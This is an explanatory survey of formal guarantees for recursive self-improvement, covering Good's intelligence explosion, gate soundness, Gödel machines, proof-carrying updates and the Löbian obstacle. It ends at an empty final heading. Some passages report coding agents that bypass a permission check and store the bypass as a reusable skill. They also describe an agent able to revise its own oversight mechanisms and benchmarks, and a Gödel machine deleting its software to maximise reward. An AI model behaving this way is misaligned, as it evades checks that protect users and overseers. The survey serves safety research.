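# Safe recursive self-improvement in AI systems: what formal guarantees can and cannot establish

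## The self-improvement loop and the parts of a guarantee

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds an improved successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but researchers have since built small working versions, and anyone who runs one needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. A formal guarantee in this setting is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, every change the rule accepts has a stated property, such as being an improvement or being no larger than a fixed limit.

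### Good's argument

Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with a passage by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The passage ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition when it quotes the passage.

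*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM lecture, already described the intelligence explosion and said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed the date would be 1978. The same essay noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Rewriting oneself and building a replacement both count as recursive self-improvement.

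Each machine being able to design a better one does not guarantee an explosion, so the argument's "unquestionably" is unjustified. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, every machine improves on its maker, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of the gains as an economic question. In its models, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by one percent. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in the paper suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own, though they appear to be strengthening.

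### What is happening now, and where it might lead

Good pictured one machine designing the next, but the process can also run through a research arrangement of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, which includes its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model); the model's weights, through training; the evaluator that defines "better"; or the research process itself. In nearly all of the papers, the system improves against a fixed outside evaluator while people audit the results. Loops that also rewrite their own evaluator are rare, but Chen and colleagues think most of the safety stakes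 lie there.

AI-assisted AI research is already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still chose the research directions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how AI assistance affected the company's pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the effect as roughly a doubling on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

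Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that nobody has a clear framework even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. The paper supports this partly with an anecdote. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including reducing cyber vulnerabilities, deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, and ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

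Conitzer attributes the spread to the members having different futures in mind. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, it might produce a far stronger version of today's AI that still acts mostly in the digital world, or AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow. It might also produce AI whose concepts people cannot grasp, so that asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer is not sure anyone has thought hard about which to expect, and concludes that no one can assert that the process is safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

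One working group that was sceptical from the start is weak evidence about a whole field. The claim also looks too strong about speed, since Cunningham and colleagues offer a framework with parameters that companies could measure. But Conitzer seems to be right about what kind of system would result. This is part of the appeal of guarantees that apply step by step. A rule that provably preserved some property from each version to the next would protect that property without any forecast of where the process ends. However, somebody has to state the property in terms that still make sense many rounds later, and in Conitzer's last scenario people may be unable to do so.

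### One round of the loop

A coding agent that repairs software bugs illustrates the steps. The agent consists of a language model and a harness. It can rewrite its own tools, which are ordinary code, but not the model's weights. A benchmark of 100 repair tasks measures each version of the agent, and a task counts as solved if the repair passes the task's tests within five minutes. One round goes as follows.

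1. The *proposer*, the part of the loop that suggests changes, writes an edit. Here the proposer is the agent itself. It reads the logs of earlier runs, notices that it wastes time rewriting whole files, and writes a tool that replaces only the lines that need changing. The version now in use is the *incumbent*, and the version with the new tool is the *candidate*.
2. Both versions attempt the benchmark. Suppose that the incumbent solves 40 tasks and the candidate 46.
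3. The *gate*, the rule that accepts or rejects a proposed change, compares the results. The simplest gate accepts whenever the candidate's count is higher.
4. If the gate accepts, the candidate replaces the incumbent. The system that results from an accepted change is the *successor*.
5. The next round starts from the successor, which is now the proposer.

The last step makes the process recursive, because an agent with a better file editor is also better at editing itself. Flaws carry over in the same way. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One behaves unsafely once and retains nothing, while the other stores the method as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it, and applies it again in later work.

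Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a loop close to this one. Their agent starts with basic tools and can edit its entire codebase. Every version goes into an archive with its results, and the best version so far writes the next edit, so the gate is a comparison with all earlier versions. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The weights of the underlying models did not change. The agent improved little on mathematics and science questions. At the start, it averaged 76% across two tests on which its reasoning model alone scored 87% and 79%.

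### True scores, proxy scores and two trivial gates

The *true score* of a system is how good it is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can compute it. For the coding agent, that might be how well it would fix the bugs its users will bring, without breaking anything else. The *proxy score* is the measurable quantity that the gate uses instead. Here, it is the number of benchmark tasks the agent solves within five minutes each. Sometimes a second proxy screens candidates before the first is measured. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, found that evaluating candidates was the main bottleneck in running time, so they have a language model compare candidate edits in pairs and run the full benchmark tasks only on the most promising ones.

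The time limit can make the two scores differ even when nothing goes wrong. Robeyns and colleagues also used a five-minute limit, and they attribute much of their agent's early gain to faster file editing and lower cost. That is a real improvement for a user in a hurry, but a user who only wants a correct repair would not have counted it as a failure when the old agent took six minutes to fix a bug.

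Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give the definitions that make a gate's reliability exact. Write $p$ for the incumbent, $q$ for the candidate and $J$ for the true score. The gate is a function $V$ with $V(p,q)=1$ if it accepts the change and $0$ if it rejects it. For all $p$ and $q$, the gate is

$$\text{sound if } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{complete if } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

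A *sound* gate never accepts a change that is not an improvement. A *complete* gate never rejects a change that is one. (Where a gate checks safety instead of improvement, soundness means that it never accepts an unsafe change.)

As Moser and colleagues note, either property alone is trivial to achieve. A gate that rejects every change is sound because it never accepts a bad one, but the coding agent then never changes. A gate that accepts every change is complete, but it installs every broken tool the agent writes. A developer's report that a gate has never let a bad change through therefore means little without the number of good changes it let through.

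A gate can easily be both sound and complete if the developer measures improvement by the proxy, the number of tasks solved, instead of by $J$. If the runs are repeatable, the developer can get both properties by letting both versions attempt the 100 tasks, stopping each attempt after five minutes, and comparing the counts.

### Size and direction

A bound on the *size* of a change limits how far the candidate may differ from the incumbent, $d(p,q)\le\varepsilon$. The distance $d$ could be the number of changed lines of code, how far the weights moved, or how much the system's output probabilities shifted. A bound on *direction* requires the candidate to score higher than the incumbent, $J(q)>J(p)$.

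Neither implies the other. Deleting one line from the coding agent's harness could remove the check that asks for permission before the agent deletes files, which is a tiny change and a bad one. A complete rewrite of its search tool is a large change and may be a good one. To get from size to safety takes a further assumption, for instance that the true score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then

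$$|J(q)-J(p)| \le L\,d(p,q) \le L\varepsilon,$$

which caps the harm that a single round can do. It caps the benefit at the same figure, and it leaves the sign open, so that after $n$ rounds in the wrong direction the loss can reach $nL\varepsilon$. The deleted line is also a reason to doubt that $L$ is small when $d$ counts lines.

Direction depends on the score used to measure it. The fourth candidate in the run by Robeyns and colleagues solved 38% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 22% for the third, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems in the style of programming contests, fell from 64% to 54%. Whether the fourth candidate was an improvement depends on what the agent is for.

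### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

A certificate is the evidence on which a gate accepts a change. Suppose a developer announces one for the coding agent's latest change: "certified improvement, 95% confidence". How much assurance it provides depends on the answers to five questions.

1. About which object? Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" in self-improvement is, and for a guarantee the question has practical consequences. A proof that the new file editor never corrupts a file is a proof about the editor, and it does not cover what the model will do with it. Nor does a better repairer of bugs have to be a better proposer of changes to itself, though the next round depends on exactly that.

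2. By which score? Robeyns and colleagues ranked their agents by a formula that gives weight 0.5 to benchmark success, 0.25 to low cost (on a scale up to $10 per problem) and 0.25 to speed (on a scale up to 300 seconds). Leaving aside its penalty for timeouts, saving one dollar per problem counts as much as five percentage points of success, and so does saving 30 seconds. An agent can therefore become "better" while solving fewer problems.

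3. Under which assumptions? The certificate for the coding agent presumably assumes that the 100 tasks resemble the users' bugs, that the agent behaves in use as it does under test, and that it cannot alter the test. The last of these takes deliberate engineering. In the system that Robeyns and colleagues built, two of the benchmarks sat inside the agent's own codebase, and the agent could also revise the oversight mechanisms that it started with.

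4. With what probability, and over which source of chance? A success rate near 40%, measured once on 50 independent tasks, has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a drop from 38% to 30%, such as the one between the fourth and fifth candidates in that run, may be luck. Picking the best of many candidates also favours the lucky ones. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, whose coding agent rewrites its own harness, guard against this by steering the search with 48 problems of a coding benchmark and reporting the result on 100 others. The 95% in the certificate covers luck of this sort. It does not cover the chance that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. A mathematical proof has no such percentage attached, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions.

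5. Over how many rounds? If a gate wrongly accepts a bad candidate 5% of the time, and 20 bad candidates come before it independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. Even a gate that makes no mistakes about its proxy can go wrong over a long run: Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every accepted change raises the score under a time limit and lowers the score without one.

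## Requiring a proof before each rewrite

Because a gate's occasional errors add up over many rounds, an obvious idea is to accept a change only when somebody, perhaps the system itself, has proved that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works this idea out in full. It presents a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas can refer to themselves, a technique the machine needs to reason about its own code.

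### How the machine works

The software has two parts, which share the computer's time. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Beside it runs a proof searcher, which is proposer and gate at once: it generates possible rewrites and looks for proofs about them. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

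$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete state at the present time $t$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the time at which the machine stops running. $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might react, weighted by their probabilities $\mu$. The machine may not have exact values for these probabilities.

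Every proof starts from axioms, which the designer stores in the initial software. For the bug-repairing agent, they would have to cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory (one of Schmidhuber's examples is that the instruction pointer of a 64-bit processor goes up by one unless a jump is due);
- the initial code itself, which involves no circularity, since a program can contain its own full description;
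- the environment, including which probability distributions might govern the bugs that users bring;
- the rewards, the costs and the utility function that combines them.

The standard axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the set.

The searcher runs short programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. These programs build a proof line by line with six special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third turns an observation of the machine's own memory into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. None of the six can add an invalid line, so verifying a finished proof is trivial. A proof technique can also store the candidate rewrite, a program called *switchprog*.

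The gate opens when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(b=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(b=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

Here $b$ is a single bit in memory, and $s(t_1)\oplus(b=1)$ is the machine's state at time $t_1$ with that bit set to 1. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*; otherwise it continues as before, including the search. The formula means that rewriting at $t_1$ yields more expected utility than continuing the search. Because checking takes time, $t_1$ lies slightly in the future. If the check finishes early enough, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until after $t_1$ and runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

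### What "globally optimal" means

This test is stricter than checking whether the candidate beats the incumbent. Suppose the coding agent would earn 1,000 points over its remaining life if nobody ever changed it. A rewrite that installs a new file editor and deletes the proof searcher would raise that to 1,100. But if the searcher kept running, it would probably find a better editor by tomorrow, and the expected total would be 1,140. The rewrite would improve on the unchanged agent, but by less than continuing the search would, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching.

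Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalizes this to any utility function that a designer can write down formally, provided the proof system is consistent, so that it never proves a contradiction. Whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes a few lines. Waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the target theorem compares the present rewrite with all of them at once.

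The term "globally optimal" overstates what the proof establishes. The proof compares a rewrite with what this particular searcher would go on to find in the time left, not with the best possible program. A slow searcher lowers the value of waiting, which makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to count as optimal. Schmidhuber does state that the optimality is relative to the initial searcher. The utilities are also expected values, so an optimal rewrite can still turn out badly.

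Over many rounds, though, the theorem is stronger than it looks, because $u$ counts rewards until the end of the machine's life. A proof about one rewrite therefore also accounts for the later rewrites it leads to. Unlike a gate based on tests, the machine does not need a new allowance for error in each round.

### What the proof rests on

All of this holds only as far as the axioms are true, and consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom that pressing a lever earns three points doesn't contradict the other axioms, even if the lever is broken. The machine could then prove that it should keep pressing the lever for as long as it runs. Moser and colleagues require a *sound* proof system, one that proves only true statements, and the Gödel machine needs this too if its rewrites are to be real improvements. This requirement is hard to meet on physical computers because, as Schmidhuber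 concedes, all hardware makes errors, and a realistic machine would have to work with statements that are true with some probability.

The utility function also has to express what people want. Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom in which total reward rises by three whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The designer presumably cares about the event that was supposed to set those bits, but the axiom mentions only the bits. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is provably better by the *old* function. This requirement rules out a switch to a bogus function that assigns huge rewards, but it also preserves the original function if that function is mistaken.

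Schmidhuber describes a case in which the greatest reward comes from stimulating a pleasure centre over and over, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber lists this case under "uninteresting environments", but it matters for safety because the theorem classes the deletion as globally optimal.

### No limit on the size of a rewrite, or on the wait for one

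The target theorem covers only whether a rewrite is an improvement, and places no limit on how much the rewrite changes. A rewrite may change only how the machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs, or it may replace the axioms with theorems derived from them, or even replace the entire program. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to prove useful than total ones, which is plausible but doesn't limit the size of a rewrite. If an axiom is wrong, a single accepted rewrite can therefore prevent the machine from achieving anything it otherwise would have.

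There is no useful limit on the wait for a proof either. The initial searcher gives each proof technique $w$ a share of the running time in proportion to a probability $P(w)$ that the designer fixes in advance. If $w$ would find the proof in $f$ steps, the search takes at most on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, since $P(w)$ does not depend on how hard the problem is. But with 50 equally likely instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of about one in $10^{34}$. Even if that technique needs only 1,000 steps, at a billion steps per second the bound is about twenty billion times the age of the universe.

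Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal search methods for constants of this kind, and points out that a Gödel machine can remove them by rewriting its searcher. To do so, it must first find a proof with the slow searcher, and the search will never succeed if no proof exists.

### Improvements that no proof reaches

Moser and colleagues call a change a *proof-carrying update* if it comes with a certificate of improvement that a fixed proof system can check. Their main example is the Gödel machine. If the proof system is sound, a gate that requires these certificates accepts only actual improvements, but they show that it must miss infinitely many others.

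A simple score is enough for the argument. Let $J(p)=1$ if program $p$ halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and $J(p)=0$ otherwise. An improvement is then a pair $(p,q)$ with $J(p)=0$ and $J(q)=1$.

A program can list every pair $(p, q)$ the gate would accept. It goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof that $J(q)>J(p)$ for some $p$ and $q$, and prints the pair if it is.

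Suppose that this list contained every true improvement. Fix a candidate $q$ that prints 1 and stops. If a program $p$ has $J(p)=0$, the pair $(p,q)$ is an improvement and eventually appears on the list. If $J(p)=1$, running $p$ eventually shows this. A computer could therefore determine whether any program halts with output 1 by running it while checking the list for its pair with $q$. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules this out, so the list must be incomplete. Infinitely many pairs must be missing, because a programmer could add a finite number by hand and complete the list.

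A finite run is enough to show that the candidate succeeds, but in general no finite observation can show that the incumbent will run forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes such a program, which Vladimir Reshetnikov produced in October 2026. It is a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer, with only 215 internal states. It searches through all the proofs of ZF, the set theory on which most of mathematics rests, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 equals 1. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

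For example, the incumbent program could run that machine and print 1 if it halts, while the candidate prints 1 immediately. Nearly any mathematician would approve the change, but a gate that accepts only ZF proofs would never allow it. Stronger axioms would settle this case but leave others unprovable. The wiki lists a 493-state machine whose halting cannot be settled even in a much stronger theory.

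The same machine shows why consistency was too weak a requirement. If ZF is consistent, adding the false axiom that ZF is inconsistent produces a system that is also consistent, yet proves that the endless search will halt and print 1. A gate built on this system would accept the search as an improvement on a program that prints 0.

Schmidhuber responds to worries about undecidability by arguing that infinite classes of programs hardly matter to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is partly right. If the environment is fully predictable and the machine's lifetime is finite, one could settle any target theorem by calculating both futures, with and without the rewrite, to the end. On the machine's own hardware, however, that would take about as long as the futures themselves, so a useful proof has to be a shortcut. It may be easy to show, for example,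 that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the small overhead of installing it, without calculating the utility of either future, but there is no guarantee of such a shortcut for the changes that matter most.

### Why the later "Gödel machines" use tests

Researchers did try to build the original. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, one of Schmidhuber's collaborators, describes a programming system in which a process can stop and inspect itself at about 50 million points per second. He considered that part of the problem solved. The remaining task was to get a theorem prover to reason about running code that includes the prover itself, although such tools are normally designed for code that is static. Steunebrink also named Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can establish about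 its own reliability, as a possible hurdle. He doubted that one could start such a machine and then leave it alone, and thought it might need occasional tests, as schoolchildren do.

Later systems dropped the proof requirement and relied on tests alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change to an AI system is beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Their example is a seemingly useful testing tool for a coding agent. The tool may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another, and its effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. The problem is more with the axioms than with the search for a proof, because nobody can write down axioms that imply how a language model will use a new tool on bugs that no user has reported yet. Faster provers would not help much, even though AI systems are now good enough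 at formal proof that Reshetnikov formalised the 215-state result with Claude.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore measures each new version on coding benchmarks. Over 80 rounds, with the model's weights frozen, its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. A test result doesn't show what a longer search would have found, so the system can get stuck at a version that every small change makes worse. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. They assume that a system that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself.

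Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this link is weak, so they judge an agent by its descendants' test results as well as its own. The paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, proves that perfect knowledge of how good an agent's best descendant will be is enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The theorem makes strong assumptions: only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, every modification uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. The original machine had a single life and used resources at every step of its search, and its theorem was interesting largely because it held under those limits. The working system also has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so it does not inherit the guarantee. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, likewise replace formal proof with statistical evidence, because proof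 is hard to obtain from noisy measurements.

Some systems still require a proof before each change, but the proof covers a narrower property than improvement. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that runs AI agents and lets them write new tools for themselves. The system is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs as well as programs, so a change that breaks a proved property does not compile. The proved properties limit what tools and agents are allowed to do. For example, a new tool may use only operations from an approved list, and an agent cannot give a sub-agent more permissions than it has itself. A useless tool can still pass if it stays within these limits.

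## Trusting a successor that reasons better

The limits in Amazon's system are provable because they concern which operations a tool may use, not whether the agent reasons well. A proof is harder to find when the candidate is a reasoner and the gate has to check whether the candidate's future conclusions will be right. A Gödel machine that replaces its own proof searcher faces this problem. Löb's theorem, which Steunebrink mentioned as a possible hurdle, rules out the most natural solution.

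### Why the parent must reason in general terms

Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same point to self-improvement. A *parent* is an agent that builds or turns into a successor. If it could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. The report calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and calls reasoning about such a successor in abstract terms *Vingean reflection*. The coding agent, for instance, cannot list the repairs a better version will make, but it might still establish that the better version makes a repair only after proving that the repair deletes no user data.

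The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, cannot represent an agent deciding whether to trust a successor that reasons better. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the model assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every consequence of what it knows, including the output of its successor's code. Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that act on formal proofs. They doubt that real agents would ever rely on proofs alone, but consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

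Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set up the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that MIRI released in 2013. An agent design *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, which approve further ones, and so on. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trusting later agents in this setting means being able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

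### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers, so $T$ can express the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi, \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, a formal theory $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only if $T$ already proves $\varphi$. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless even when $\varphi$ is still an open question.

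The derivation uses three facts: if $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in $T$; $T$ proves that when an implication and its premise are both provable in $T$, so is the conclusion; and $T$ proves the first fact about itself. The derivation starts with a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability and the assumption $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$.

1. By construction, $L\leftrightarrow(\Box L\rightarrow\varphi)$.
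2. A proof of $L$ therefore yields a proof of its right-hand side: $\Box L\rightarrow\Box(\Box L\rightarrow\varphi)$.
3. Distributing the box gives $\Box L\rightarrow(\Box\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi)$.
4. Since $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\Box L$, this shortens to $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
5. With the assumption, $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$.
6. That is the right-hand side of line 1, so $T$ has proved $L$, and hence also $\Box L$.
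7. Lines 5 and 6 give $\varphi$.

Putting "0 equals 1" for $\varphi$ produces Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency proves a contradiction.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent acts only on what $T$ proves, and the candidate follows the same rule with the same $T$. Let $S(b)$ mean "action $b$ is safe".

1. The parent reads the candidate's code and proves that the candidate takes an action only after finding a proof that it is safe: $T\vdash \text{takes}(b)\rightarrow\Box S(b)$.
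2. To approve the candidate, it needs $T\vdash\text{takes}(b)\rightarrow S(b)$ for every action $b$ open to the candidate.
3. The missing link is $T\vdash\Box S(b)\rightarrow S(b)$, which amounts to "whatever $T$ proves about safety is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a $T$ that proves this link for some $b$ also proves $S(b)$ itself.

If the parent had the link for every action, $T$ would prove every action safe, including deleting the user's files. If $T$ also proves that deleting the files is unsafe, then $T$ is inconsistent and the gate will accept anything. Proving each action safe individually would require the parent to work through the successor's decisions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

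This does not mean that $T$ is unreliable. A mathematician who believes that $T$ is sound can see at once that the candidate is safe, but the parent cannot conclude this because it acts only on theorems of $T$. Moser and colleagues call the two ways to fail here inconsistency and conservatism. A conservative parent rejects any successor that acts on its own proofs, however good that successor is.

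Trusting the successor without a proof leads to a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*. For example, an agent might have to press a button on some day, no matter which. Each morning it assumes that tomorrow's version will press it, so it does something else, and no version ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant say that such agents tend to be consistent but not trustworthy.

### Two kinds of escape

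A theory can justify trust in a weaker theory, but not in itself. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. $T_1$ adds to $T_0$ every statement of the form "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", and $T_2$ adds to $T_1$ the same statements about $T_1$. A chain of three agents then works as follows.

1. Agent A reasons in $T_2$ and considers agent B, which acts on proofs in $T_1$. A's axioms include "if $T_1$ proves $b$ safe, then $b$ is safe", so A approves B.
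2. B approves agent C, which acts on proofs in $T_0$, for the same reason.
3. C has no such axiom about $T_0$. By Löb's theorem, it cannot approve even a copy of itself.

Starting from $T_{100}$ allows a hundred approvals instead of two. Starting from an infinite level still allows only finitely many, because the first step down must land on a specific lower level, and every such descent ends after finitely many steps. The successors also get worse at mathematics, although the method was meant to justify trust in better reasoners. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player eventually wins whatever the order of the cuts. $T_0$ can prove this for hydras of any one height, but only $T_1$ can prove it for all heights at once.

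Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore look for endless chains in which no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start, as Weaver puts it in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). One of their constructions uses an infinite series of theories. Theory $n$ accepts the proofs of theory $n+1$ on the condition that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. If ZF is consistent, every number meets the condition, so each theory in the series accepts the proofs of the next. But if the theories could prove that every number meets the condition, Löb's theorem would make them inconsistent. They avoid this by proving instead that ZF is inconsistent, a belief few people would want an agent to act on.

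The other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory $T_\kappa$. It contains a symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number whose value the theory leaves open, and the axiom

$$\kappa>0\;\rightarrow\;\big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi[\kappa-1]\big),$$

where $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with $\kappa-1$ in place of $\kappa$. Agents look for proofs that an action is "safe for $\kappa$ steps". When a successor finds such a proof, the parent may conclude that the action is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps, provided $\kappa$ is positive. Each level of trust uses up one step.

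The theory can be shown to be consistent by induction on $\kappa$. When $\kappa=0$, the new axiom is vacuously true. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, so is everything the theory proves, and this makes the new axiom true when $\kappa$ is $n+1$. The same proof therefore works whether $\kappa$ is read as three or as three billion. The drawback is that $\kappa$ doesn't correspond to anything in the world. The agent cannot prove that $\kappa$ is positive, and its designer has to state the goal as something that lasts for a number of steps.

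Demski and Garrabrant add that results in this line of work cover only limited decision procedures, such as *satisficers*, which take any action that clears a threshold. A satisficing parent approves any successor that is good enough, a weaker standard than the Gödel machine's requirement that a rewrite be better than continuing to search.

### Shorter proofs and probabilities

Real provers give up after a limited search, so one might hope that a theorem about proofs of any length would not affect them. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that it does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states Critch's version for a claim $\varphi[k]$ that depends on a number $k$, with $\Box_k$ for "has a proof of at most $k$ symbols". If the theory proves, for all $k$ above some number, that

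$$\Box_k(\varphi[k])\rightarrow\varphi[k],$$

then $\varphi[k]$ has a proof within $k$ symbols for every sufficiently large $k$. A parent that accepted its successor's proofs up to any length budget would run into the old trouble once the budget was large. For one fixed budget it could in principle check every possible proof, but that is case-by-case inspection again.

The bounded theorem can also be used to prove that programs will cooperate. Consider a program that cooperates in a game if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other player will cooperate. When the program plays against its own copy, each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. Löb's theorem guarantees that these proofs exist when $k$ is large enough, so both copies cooperate.

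Replacing certainty with probability gets around the obstacle more convincingly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. The probabilities act as market prices. On day $n$, a contract that pays one dollar if the sentence $\varphi$ is true costs $P_n(\varphi)$ dollars. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

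A logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Suppose that on day 100 it considers a conjecture it will have studied much further by day 10,000. Given that its later probability will be above 0.9, its present probability should be about 0.9 or more, with an error that goes to zero as the starting day gets later. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor also becomes nearly certain, as day $n$ gets later, that its theory has no proof of a contradiction with $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. It never has to prove the general statement that would make Löb's theorem apply.

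This is Vingean trust of a kind, since the inductor has not yet computed its later beliefs. But the guarantee puts no bound on how long the error takes to become small, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. The future reasoner is also the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a successor may run a different one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as a limit on self-improving language models, and likewise replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon.

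### Whether a successor keeps the goal

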